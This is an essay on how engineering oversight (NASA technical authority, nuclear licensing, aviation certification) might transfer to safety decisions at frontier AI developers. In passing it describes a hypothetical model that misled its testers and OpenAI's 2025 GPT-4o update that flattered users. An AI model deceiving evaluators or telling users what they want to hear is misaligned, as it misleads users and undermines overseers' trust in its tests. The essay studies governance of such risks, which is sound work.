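# Technical authority over AI safety in the absence of established engineering standards

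## The argument and the terms it uses

Technical authority is the power to set technical requirements, to judge whether a design or an operation meets them, and to grant or refuse exceptions. NASA and the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme both give this power to designated engineers outside the project they judge. Suppose one of those engineers has to certify a spacecraft bracket. The written requirement is that it carry 1.4 times the heaviest load it will meet in flight, but it cracked at 1.2 times that load in testing. The engineer refuses to sign. The project manager may be angry about the schedule but has little room to argue, because the requirement is written down and the manager has no power to change it.

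Suppose the head of safety at a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) learns, a week before a release, that the new model misled its testers in a few of several hundred test runs. The head of safety wants to delay the release. Colleagues answer that the test was artificial, that last year's model did much the same, and that users in a small trial liked the new one. Nobody can point to a document that sets a limit on such runs. The chief executive listens to everyone and then releases the model.

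One explanation of the difference is that the engineer can base a refusal on an established standard, while the head of safety has no such standard to use. If so, copying NASA's organisation chart would not be enough for an AI company to get the same kind of refusal.

### Authority, advice and consultation

The holder of technical authority is an engineer who controls a project's requirements. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, the agency's current description of the role, gives the holder an independent view of the project and the power to approve requirement changes and waivers. The project manager controls nearly everything else and remains responsible for the project's safe conduct and outcome.

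A requirement here is a statement precise enough to check a product or process against. A codified standard is a written requirement that a profession accepts or a regulator sets. The distinction matters because a company can weaken its own requirements at will but cannot weaken a codified standard on its own.

A waiver is formal permission to proceed although a requirement is not met. Waivers are common because complicated hardware seldom meets every line of its specification. Before the first space shuttle flight after the 2003 loss of Columbia, about 300 requests for waivers or deviations were waiting for a decision, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). Much of the real power therefore lies with whoever can grant the exceptions. If a project manager can waive a requirement alone, it is in practice a recommendation. Under NASA's *Waiver Process*, the organisations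 that agreed to a requirement must also agree to any waiver of it, unless they have formally delegated the decision.

According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, only people with a formal delegation that runs back to the agency's Administrator hold technical authority, and their funding does not come from the project. Their authority is independent in the sense that they neither report to the project they judge nor depend on it for money. They can have the same training and employer as the project's engineers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the purpose of such independence in other high-risk industries, which is to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety by separating those who assess a risk from those who decide whether to take it. Most of the twelve AI companies in that review had no such mechanism for their safety decisions.

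Authority is binding when it can stop something and the managers responsible for the product cannot override that decision on their own. A refusal can nearly always be reversed by someone, since NASA's Administrator is above both the engineers and the project managers, and a company's board is above everyone who works there. The refusal is still binding if the managers, who have a deadline to meet, must persuade someone higher up to reverse it.

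Advice is weaker than technical authority because managers can ignore it. Until late 2004, NASA's chief engineers typically advised the Administrator, and Government Executive reported that they did not always have much influence. Rex Geveden, who held the same title in 2005, was the first to own the agency's technical requirements. Only he, or experts acting on his behalf, could waive them, and the shuttle could not fly without his signature.

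A duty to consult is stronger than advice but weaker than binding authority. Managers must ask the safety staff, and perhaps answer them in writing, but may then go ahead with a release even if the staff object. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule, under which AI companies would document every safety objection, reply to it in writing and pass it up a separate reporting chain. Such a rule makes an objection harder to ignore, because someone has to sign the reasons for doing so.

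These powers can be hard to tell apart from outside, since each puts a safety person in the meeting. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes an example at OpenAI in 2024. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities and recommended measures, the company's leadership decided what to do, and the board could veto the leadership's decisions. The safety staff could only make recommendations. The board had binding authority on paper, but it relied for its information on groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

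### The five premises

No single author seems to make the whole case against giving AI safety staff binding authority. The version below is a reconstruction from statements that people made for different purposes, and several of those people would reject the conclusion.

1. Technical authority binds because it is power over written requirements.
2. Those requirements rest on settled knowledge, expressed as design margins (the measured distance between what a system will undergo and what it can withstand).
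3. Frontier AI has no such requirements and no such margins.
4. Without them, a safety objection is one opinion among several, and management may fairly overrule it.
5. The people competent to judge a frontier model are largely the people who build such models, so an overseer lacks either competence or independence.

The first premise draws on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which recommended that NASA set up an engineering authority with the sole power to waive technical standards. The Board studied organisations with good records in dangerous work, including the Navy's submarine and reactor programmes, and concluded that their technical and safety engineers controlled the whole process of setting, maintaining and waiving requirements. NASA's head of safety, by contrast, was responsible for policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but not for carrying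 out the safety work.

That is good evidence that binding authority and control of requirements go together, but weaker evidence that the authority comes from the requirements. The Board also observed that NASA's requirements were already clearly documented before the accident. They were easier to waive than the Navy's. NASA therefore had written requirements without binding authority, which suggests that written requirements are not sufficient for it. The argument, however, depends on whether they are necessary.

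Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who earlier worked as a physicist at an engineering research firm, gives the clearest statement of the second premise in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He writes that high-reliability engineers know exactly what the thing they are building is supposed to do and exactly what conditions it will face. They also have models that connect the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole. They compare test measurements with these models because a mismatch reveals something the models left out, which merely passing a test would not. They base margins and redundancy on this understanding. On this account, engineers can rely on the 1.4 in the bracket requirement because they know how metal fails and have measured the loads.

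In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), the sociologist John Downer gives a reason to doubt that the knowledge is always so settled. He looked at how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, including the test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The rules set the speed of the bird at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the maximum speed allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that the test becomes less severe above 200 knots, because at 200 knots a fan blade is more likely to absorb the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association doubted that anyone had shown this, but engine makers still have to pass the test at 200 knots. If the case is typical, as Downer thinks it is, a standard can settle a question for certification while experts still disagree about it. The second premise would then be too strong, and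 AI might be able to have binding rules before the science is settled.

A comparison in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) supports the third premise. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. These thresholds are used as a proxy for risk, but they don't specify how likely or how severe the harm would be. Barkett and colleagues add that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline.

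Byrnes goes further and doubts that anyone could write an engineering specification for an AI that is valuable because it does things nobody has thought of yet. But Byrnes is writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning a future system that could found and run a company by itself, while the third premise is about models that companies sell now. Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of documentation listing specific behaviours and error tolerances. So people who work on the problem disagree about whether the gap is permanent.

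The third premise is defensible if it means that AI companies' safety documents lack the standing of a codified standard, and that nobody has measured how far a given model is from failing. It can't mean that the companies have nothing in writing. By spring 2025 OpenAI had published the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and had a set of safety evaluations that could block a launch, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

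The same OpenAI document best illustrates the fourth premise. In April 2025, the company was about to update GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they say. It considered whether to withhold the update on the basis of subjective impressions alone, and decided to launch. The updated model turned out to be markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

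This outcome fits the fourth premise, since OpenAI overrode an objection that had no standard behind it because the metrics were favourable. The word "fairly" is harder to defend, since OpenAI itself concluded that it had made the wrong call. It then promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. This would make judgement binding without a margin, which, according to the argument, a company has no good reason to do. The case is an imperfect test, though, because the testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and the company's account does not mention anyone with safety responsibilities asking for a halt.

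The fifth premise does not depend on the other four. Barkett and colleagues argue that building frontier systems generates the expertise to evaluate them, so the expertise collects inside the developers and outsiders fall further behind each year. Aviation has the same problem despite its extensive codified standards, so such standards do not solve it. Downer reports that the FAA delegates much of its certification work to engineers employed by the manufacturers, because its own staff lack the close familiarity that the judgements need. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had for this reason delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system.

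*From Principles to Rules* (2024) contrasts frontier AI with nuclear power, where early regulators knew more than the industry did because the US military had developed the technology first.

The fifth premise also shifts the meaning of "independence". By NASA's definition, an engineer can have the same training as the project team and still be independent, provided that the salary and the orders come from elsewhere. The premise needs a stricter sense, in which shared training undermines independence because people who learned the same craft in the same place tend to miss the same things. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people think, and changing the reporting lines would not show whether it is.

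### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The strong form of the conclusion is that binding authority over safety is impossible at a frontier AI developer while codified standards are missing. The weak form is that such authority is possible but has to be based on something other than standards.

Taken literally, the strong form is hard to believe, because a board could resolve tomorrow that no model will be released without a named person's signature. A defender would presumably reply that the arrangement could not last. The first time that person blocked a lucrative release on disputed evidence, the board could not tell a sound refusal from an overcautious one, and it would take the power back. This is a prediction about how boards behave, and it depends on an exclusive version of the first premise, in which only a written requirement can keep a refusal from being overturned.

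The weak form claims only that requirements support technical authority in engineering, which leaves room for other supports. Caputo proposes several, modelled on independent government agencies. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest from its own securities. Caputo would give OpenAI's safety groups protection against removal, appointments that the board ratifies, and money set aside in advance. None of these measures depends on a codified standard. The Fed's interest-rate decisions are binding even though they are judgement calls that economists constantly dispute. Caputo admits that American courts have been turning against this kind of insulation, so it may be less reliable than it looks.

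Another candidate is the burden of proof. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that an operation must be proved safe before it goes ahead, and faulted NASA for making its engineers prove it unsafe. Under such a rule, the head of safety could withhold approval because the product team had not shown that the model was safe, even if the model had not failed a numerical threshold. Someone would still have to judge whether the team's evidence was good enough.

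Barkett and colleagues accept most of the third and fifth premises but still recommend safety bodies that can halt a deployment and that managers under pressure to ship cannot override. They would evidently reject the strong conclusion. They are specific about whom such a body should report to, but much less specific about what it could cite when the product team says the evidence is thin.

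## How NASA gave engineers power over safety requirements

After the loss of Columbia, the accident's investigators specified what NASA's safety engineers should control and whom they should answer to. Recommendation R7.5-1 in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* lists eight functions as the minimum for an independent engineering authority over the space shuttle. Some of these functions depend more on a written standard than others.

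| Function in R7.5-1 | Does it presuppose a standard? |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for the whole shuttle programme | Partly. Engineers must know enough to write a useful standard, but none has to exist at the start |
| Be the only body that can waive those standards | Yes. Without a standard there is nothing to waive |
| Analyse trends and risks, from subsystems up to the whole enterprise | No. It takes data and judgement |
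| Own the systems for analysing failure modes and reporting hazards | No. It takes control of the records and knowledge of how parts fail |
| Analyse hazards across the whole system | No. It takes judgement about how parts interact |
| Decide what is and is not an anomaly | Partly. A specification helps, but engineers can also go by what they expected to see |
| Verify independently that the shuttle is ready to launch | Partly. Some launch criteria are in writing and the rest is judgement |
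| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | Partly. NASA must certify against something, though the authority helps to decide what |

Only the power over waivers is meaningless without a standard. An AI company could already give its safety staff most of the other functions, for example by putting them in charge of incident reports and letting them decide which test results are abnormal. This counts against the claim that technical authority is only power over written requirements. But the claim is partly right, because most of the functions that need no standard only produce information. Engineers also need the power to refuse, and the Board offered them two forms of it: control of waivers and verification of launch readiness.

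Deciding what counts as an anomaly affects which problems get a proper investigation. Foam insulation had been coming off the shuttle's external fuel tank near the struts that join it to the orbiter. A more detailed analysis might have shown NASA how serious the foam loss was before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. Under R7.5-1, engineers with no stake in the launch schedule would have decided whether the foam loss was an anomaly.

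The Board wanted the authority to be funded directly by headquarters and to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety organisation. Before flying again, NASA only had to prepare a detailed plan for these changes. It then had to report to Congress every year on its progress. The Board's executive summary, as NASA later quoted it, did not prescribe a detailed organisational structure, so NASA had to work out the design itself.

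### Warrants for named engineers

In May 2004, nine months after the Board reported, NASA's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details of the new technical authority, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). NASA had already opened a separate body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which investigates technical problems at the request of managers, engineers and anonymous tipsters. It handled 49 requests in its first six months. The centre told reporters that it could stop a flight or the use of a piece of hardware, but the new authority would control requirements.

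NASA's Administrator delegated technical authority to the Chief Engineer, who used warrants to delegate parts of it to experts with a proven record. Each warrant belonged to a person rather than a job, so a successor would presumably have needed a new one.

System warrants covered a vehicle or a large part of one. The shuttle had three (for the orbiter, the propulsion systems and ground operations), and the International Space Station had one. Discipline warrants covered a technical field, such as system safety engineering, across all of NASA. A warrant holder set the technical standards within the warrant's scope, checked that designs conformed to them, and decided whether to approve exceptions. The job also required a good deal of judgement from the start, because the holder had to make sure that engineers had analysed the hazards, compare technical alternatives, and state a position at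 the reviews before a flight.

No warrant holder could monitor a whole spacecraft alone, so each relied on a network of "trusted agents" around the agency to collect and analyse data on technical problems. The warrant holder remained accountable. Warrant holders were not allowed to report to a programme manager, and they charged their hours to an Agency Service Pool, a headquarters fund that the programmes did not control. Trusted agents charged their work for warrant holders to the same pool, but they also had project work to do.

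The warrants covered every NASA programme that involved human safety, which was more than the Board had asked for. But a warrant holder had the same authority as the programme manager only on questions of human safety, and the manager still decided how to balance cost and schedule. If they disagreed about whether something was safe, the dispute could go up to headquarters, so a warrant holder's refusal was binding on the manager.

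### How such an authority gains or loses influence

NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help assess the scheme while it was still new, and the Chief Engineer's office paid for part of the work. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated the shuttle programme with the new authority in place. System dynamics represents an organisation as quantities that feed back on one another. For example, a run of successful launches makes managers more confident, so they spend less on safety, and the risk rises for years before anyone notices.

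The researchers first listed four ways the authority could fail. It could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long to decide, or make good decisions that had no effect on the hardware. They applied this list to each part of NASA involved in safety decisions and identified 250 separate risks. They counted overcautious and slow decisions as failures partly because such decisions would make the authority lose support inside NASA. An AI company's board might likewise withdraw a veto that was used too cautiously or too slowly.

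The model had nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, the resources and skills available for safety work, management's perception of success, and the authority itself. The researchers ran it 200 times, randomly varying the authority's starting parameters by up to 30% in either direction.

The authority succeeded in more than 75% of the runs. Its effectiveness and credibility rose quickly, and risk stayed low for a long time. A slow decline followed because safety came to look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere.

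In the other runs, the authority's credibility rose at first and then collapsed because of some combination of too few staff, too little money and too little support. When accidents began, managers put more resources into safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to make a difference. They still had formal power over waivers but no longer had the standing to refuse them. Swamped with problems, they and the safety staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

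Dulac and colleagues also looked for early signs of such a collapse. A buildup of waivers was a poor indicator because it became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier warning. As that number grew, the trusted agents ran short of time and cut corners, their fixes got worse, and more problems came back to them. The most promising indicator was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since people inside an organisation know which jobs carry prestige.

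The study also found a weakness in the scheme's independence. Warrant holders had their own budget and chain of command, but much of their information came from people who lacked that independence. Trusted agents had to do work for the projects they reported on. The scheme's performance also depended heavily on analyses by safety employees outside it, some of whom worked for contractors.

The 75% is the share of runs that went well when the researchers varied the parameters by an amount they had chosen, so it should not be read as NASA's chance of success. The timescale is also unrealistic. In a typical successful run, a serious incident or accident came at around month 850, more than 70 years in, while the Board had discussed a potential service life of 40 years for the shuttle. The researchers built the feedback loops themselves, from interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience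 of NASA, so the results depend on one informed view of the agency.

The simulation can't show whether authority depends on standards, because no run removed NASA's standards. Its results do suggest that an authority needs more than control of requirements to stay influential, and that staff, money and reputation matter a great deal. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) point out in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* that NASA introduced new protections after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but these slowly degraded until the same pressure to perform contributed to the loss of Columbia. They expected any reform that changed only policies and job descriptions to degrade in the same way.

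### Griffin's change in 2006

NASA replaced the warrants before anyone could see how well they would work. In 2006, under Michael Griffin, who had become Administrator after the scheme began, the agency began moving technical authority into its centres' existing engineering organisations. It planned to abolish both the system and discipline warrants. Authority would instead run from the Administrator through each centre's director to its engineering managers and to a chief engineer for each project. The organisation responsible for a discipline would own that discipline's requirements, rather than a single person.

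NASA also created a group of Technical Fellows, senior experts paid at the same level as its executives. They took over some of the discipline warrant holders' work, such as looking after agency-wide standards, but they had no technical authority.

The rationale was that NASA lacked technical expertise across the board, and that the people who did the engineering should be clearly responsible for it. The change also fitted the MIT study's suggestion, based on the overload of investigations, that NASA might benefit from distributing technical decisions more widely. But it put the engineers who judged a project in the same organisation as many of those who worked on it.

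Griffin explained the new division of labour in an email to NASA executives in April 2006. A programme manager works within limits that other people set: the law fixes the budget, outside commitments often fix the schedule, and the technical authority fixes the requirements for safe operation. The manager is free to decide anything inside those limits but cannot move them. Before a flight, the Administrator would receive three separate certifications:

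- The technical authority certifies that the requirements, if met, will support safe operation.
- The programme manager certifies that the programme has met them.
- The safety and mission assurance organisation, which checks compliance, certifies that the manager has complied.

An inspector can do much of the work behind the manager's and the safety organisation's certificates by comparing test records with the requirements. The technical authority certifies that the requirements themselves are sufficient, which engineers have to judge from what they know about how the vehicle behaves and fails. An AI company could probably reproduce the first two certificates now, using its published safety policies as the requirements. Certifying that those policies are sufficient would be much harder, and the lack of settled knowledge about AI systems causes the most difficulty at this step.

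Some engineers thought Griffin meant that they owned all of a programme's requirements, and in May he corrected them. Requirements for what a mission should achieve belonged to the programmes and their directors. Engineers could argue that a programme was making a bad technical trade-off, but the programme made the final decision unless the Administrator's office overruled it, which Griffin said would be "a big deal".

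### The rules in force

NASA still broadly follows this division. Its present rules are in an interim directive that took effect on 9 December 2024 (NASA 2024). NASA later extended the directive to 31 January 2026 while a revision awaited approval, so some of the wording may have changed since. The Chief Engineer's office still exists, and in October 2026 NASA named the astronaut Christina Koch acting deputy chief engineer (NASA 2026).

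NASA now has three types of technical authority, according to its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023): engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Engineering authority passes from the Administrator to the associate administrator, the Chief Engineer, the centre directors and then selected individuals. The engineers who do a project's detailed work do not hold this authority. Centre managers outside the project sign the performance appraisals of the people who hold it, but the project manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority.

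NASA has had to work to keep track of the independent funding for these posts. According to its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018), a senior council approved a plan that year to identify the minimum core of independently funded posts and look for gaps and possible excess. The plan also called for updating the recorded funding sources to match what NASA was already doing.

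Perhaps the most important power in the 2024 directive concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after a project has taken its precautions. Any decision that involves residual risk to safety or mission success needs the formal agreement of the responsible technical authorities, based on its technical merits. If people could be hurt, those who will take the risk, or their representatives, must also consent, and the manager must formally accept the risk.

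This rule does not mention a standard. A project could meet every requirement and still need the engineers to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable. The strong form of the argument is hard to reconcile with this rule. A defender could reply that NASA's engineers judge residual risk using test data and design margins, and that their agreement would be worth little without these. That is a fair point about the quality of the decision, but a defender who makes it accepts that a rule can make a judgement binding.

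The directive allows exceptions to requirements through a process called "tailoring", which NASA describes as an expected part of setting requirements. Anyone who requests an exception must give reasons, an evaluation of the risk and supporting evidence. The organisation that set the requirement normally decides. However, a project's own engineering authority can grant exceptions to some technical requirements that the project has derived from higher-level ones, if an independent expert in the technology agrees. The process is quicker when a requirement is irrelevant to a project, because the person with delegated oversight of that requirement can rule it non-applicable without a waiver.

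NASA's rules don't make it entirely clear how firmly a technical authority's decision binds a manager. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which gave guidance on the 2007 version, stated that a programme is bound by a technical authority's direction about that authority's own requirements, and can either accept it or ask for a review at a higher level. The 2024 directive asks the two sides to settle a disagreement before anyone acts on it, whenever possible. But it also lets the manager "proceed at risk" during the appeal if that seems best for the project, as long as the next level up on both sides knows about it.

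Read by itself, that clause would let a manager override the engineers until the appeal was decided. It presumably exists so that design work or manufacturing can continue during a dispute. A manager would struggle to use it to justify launching a crew over the engineers' objection, because that decision involves a residual risk and needs their agreement. But a company that copied the clause without the rule on residual risk would let its product managers get around any veto, since a model can reach millions of users before an appeal is over.

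In 2004 the Engineering and Safety Center spoke of stopping flights, but the directive gives it a weaker role. Projects must give it the data it asks for and respond to its assessments, which is closer to a duty to consult.

Anyone on a project team can object to a decision, whether or not they hold technical authority. NASA (2013) traces this protection for dissenters to the findings of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Team members may agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is meant for a substantive disagreement that is important enough to need a timely review by senior managers.

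A Formal Dissent goes to at least two levels of management above the original decision. If there is time, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each side recommends. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and document it afterwards. Management must document its answer, which becomes part of the project's permanent record. A centre director can ask for a faster route to the top. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal level by level up to the Administrator.

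Griffin described the Administrator's office as the only place in NASA where programme and engineering requirements meet. The Administrator, who decides safety disputes that nobody below could settle, is therefore also responsible for the budget and the launch date.

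## What codified standards and design margins let an overseer do

A calculation can settle some disputes before they reach the Administrator. Engineers compare the stress they expect a structural part to undergo with the stress its material can take. Stress is force per unit of area, usually given in megapascals (MPa).

NASA's method uses two quantities with similar names. The factor of safety is a multiplier. Engineers estimate the heaviest load the part should meet during its working life, and multiply it by the factor to find the load that the part must be able to carry. The margin of safety is whatever strength the part has beyond that. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), the agency's current standard on the subject, gives a formula for the margin, which for stress comes to:

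margin = allowable stress ÷ (factor × expected stress) − 1

Suppose the factor of safety is 1.4 and a metal strut has an allowable stress of 500 MPa. Engineers derive the allowable stress from tests of the material and set it cautiously because samples vary. They expect a stress of at most 300 MPa in flight, so the strut must withstand 1.4 × 300 = 420 MPa. The margin is 500 ÷ 420 − 1 = +0.19, which means the strut is 19% stronger than required and passes.

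Some months later, a vibration test shows that the launch will shake the strut harder than the engineers had assumed, so they raise the expected stress to 370 MPa. The strut must now withstand 518 MPa. The margin falls to −0.035, and the project has to redesign the strut or ask the technical authority for a waiver.

The engineer can refuse the strut even if nobody believes it will break. It should still survive 370 MPa comfortably, but the project has used up part of a reserve that the standard requires it to keep. The manager could have predicted the refusal, since anyone can calculate that the margin reaches zero at about 357 MPa. Making the strut about 4% thicker in cross-section would probably fix the problem, and this change would cost far less at the drawing stage than after the strut is installed in a spacecraft.

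### Where the 1.4 comes from

The 1.4 in the example is NASA's minimum factor for the ultimate strength of metal structures, which is the most a part can bear without failing. A separate factor applies to yield, the point at which the metal deforms permanently and harmfully, and it depends on how the project tests the part. If engineers test a duplicate, they load it to 1.4 times the expected maximum, and the yield factor is only 1.0. If they test the part that will fly, they stop at 1.2 times so as not to ruin it, and the yield factor rises to 1.25. This approach is cheaper, but engineers have to rely on calculations to show that the part would survive loads between 1.2 and 1.4 times the expected maximum.

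The factors also get larger where engineers know less. Stress in a composite part is hard to calculate near a joint or a change in thickness, so the factor there is 2.0 if a failure could hurt someone. A project that wants to skip strength testing generally needs larger factors too, and it must also have a good reason to trust the analysis, for example that the part closely resembles one that passed its tests.

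This only partly supports the premise that requirements rest on settled knowledge. NASA says it uses fixed factors, instead of calculating the probability of failure, because experience has shown them to be adequate. It does not derive the 1.4 from a theory of how metal fails. The settled knowledge is mostly in the other numbers, since the standard requires well-defined loads and assumes materials whose properties engineers have already measured under the relevant conditions. The European equivalent, ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2019), likewise assumes recognised methods for working out the loads and a design that engineers can analyse.

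These preconditions give the overseer a second way to refuse. Under NASA's standard, the technical authority may accept a calculation with these factors only if the preconditions hold. An engineer who thinks the project guessed its loads can therefore reject a margin of +0.19 without disputing the arithmetic.

### Limits on a nuclear reactor

Engineers can't test a working reactor to failure as they can a strut, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets limits on the results of calculations. Most reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the cladding heats up and reacts with steam. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), limits the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,200 °F,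 or about 1,200 °C. It also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen the reaction may produce.

The plant's owner must run the calculation for pipe breaks of many sizes and positions, to include the worst. The owner must also either compare the model with experiments and allow for its uncertainty, or use pessimistic assumptions that the NRC prescribes. One such assumption, according to the eCFR, is the distribution of power in the core that gives the most severe result.

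The rule also covers mistakes in the model. If the sizes of changes and errors, regardless of direction, add up to more than 50 °F, the owner must report them within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. For example, if one error made the calculated temperature 30 °F too high and another made it 30 °F too low, the total is 60 °F, and the owner must report it even though the corrected temperature is the same as before. The regulator then learns that the owner understood the plant less well than everyone thought, which might matter more than the temperature. If a correction takes the result over 2,200 °F, the owner must propose immediate steps to comply.

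Experts have challenged the limit from both sides. Mark Leyse petitioned the NRC to change its cooling rules because experiments suggested they were not cautious enough. The agency refused, according to its *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. In 2022 Ralph Meyer asked the NRC to drop the temperature limit, which was still in the regulations in July 2026. As with the aviation rule on bird strikes, reactor owners had to comply while specialists argued about whether the number was right.

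Technical specifications, which are part of each operating licence, govern the daily running of a plant. They turn the assumptions of the safety analysis into instructions for the control room. In an example from the NRC, if the analysis assumed a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications make that the limit. Under the eCFR's *Technical specifications*, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and the owner can't restart it until the Commission agrees.

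The specifications also list the minimum equipment that must be working. Suppose one of two emergency pumps fails while the reactor is running normally. The other pump would probably be enough in an accident, but the NRC generally requires all the redundant parts of a safety system to work, so that one more failure would not disable the system. The operators might have three days to repair the pump. If they can't, they must shut the reactor down or take another action that the specifications permit.

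One plant's specifications, in NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, even covered situations that their writers had not foreseen. If the plant could not meet a condition and no specific instruction applied, it had to shut down, even without proof that the situation was dangerous. It had to go to hot shutdown immediately and to cold shutdown within the next 36 hours, unless the operators corrected the problem.

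Shutting down is not always the safer choice. NRC's *Issue 59* compared the risk of shutting down a reactor whose emergency equipment was already degraded with the risk of letting it run. The answer depended heavily on how likely the shutdown was to interrupt the feedwater that cools the plant. Whoever writes a default must therefore know which state is safe. The choice is easier for an AI company before a release, because an unreleased model cannot harm customers.

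An owner who wants to modify a plant does not always need permission. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* allows a change without the NRC's prior approval if it leaves the technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. Four of these ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or a malfunction that the safety analysis already covers. The others ask whether it would:

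- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method that the owner used in the safety analysis.

The criterion about methods prevents an owner from turning a bad result into a good one by choosing a more lenient method. An owner can freely switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose, and can adjust the existing one only if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

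The owner's engineers still have to use judgement, because "minimal" is not a number. According to NRC (1999), the NRC's commissioners chose the word deliberately when they told their staff to loosen the earlier test. But the engineers' question is much narrower than whether the plant is safe. They must write down their reasons, keep the records of changes to the plant until its licence ends, and send the regulator a summary at least every two years.

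### What the overseer gains

The NASA engineer and the nuclear regulator both have the following, none of which is available to the head of safety who wants to delay a model because it misled its testers.

1. A shared test. The project team and the engineer can do the same calculation and both get −0.035. They may still argue about whether 370 MPa is right, but they are now arguing about something they can measure.
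2. A default of "no". If nobody makes a decision about the strut, it doesn't fly. If nobody repairs the pump, the reactor shuts down. Where a release goes ahead unless someone stops it, running out of time favours the release.
3. A burden on whoever wants the exception. NASA treats its factors as minimums unless an adequate risk assessment justifies lower ones, so the engineer does not have to show that the strut will fail.
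4. A written record. A later investigator can find out who accepted the lower figure and why, and the person signing knows this.
5. Protection from the charge of personal caution. The engineer did not choose 1.4 and would have applied it to anyone's strut. A manager who calls the engineer timid still has a strut with a negative margin.

An AI company could adopt the default, the burden and the record now, without new science. The shared test and the protection are harder to establish, because people have to accept a test before they know whose project will fail it.

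A standard protects the overseer against pressure from the project, but whoever owns the standard can still change it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let plant owners use calculations of overall risk when they decide whether a change needs approval. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, owners could also propose alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure or radiation dose. They could change some methods of analysis without asking, if the NRC had approved their programme for checking those methods. The agency would then spend less effort on each calculation and more on the process behind it. In the NRC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". In September, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), Nieh said a further set of changes, which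 would also apply to existing plants, would keep "strong safety margins".

Whether or not these changes are wise, it matters to an overseer that they are slow and public, because a plant manager who wants to restart a reactor on Friday can't get the limit changed by then. The July proposal ran to 553 pages, the NRC took comments on it until the end of August, and Nieh hoped for a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. By late October the agency had completed only one major change to its reactor rules under the president's order to speed up licensing. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes it as a narrower rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects.

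### When a margin misleads

A large margin can give false comfort if nobody really knows the load. The physicist Richard Feynman described a case in his appendix to the 1986 report on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and on some earlier flights hot gas had eroded the rings. In deciding that Challenger could fly, officials noted that the erosion on one of those flights had gone only a third of the way through the ring's radius. They claimed a "safety factor of three" because, in an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep.

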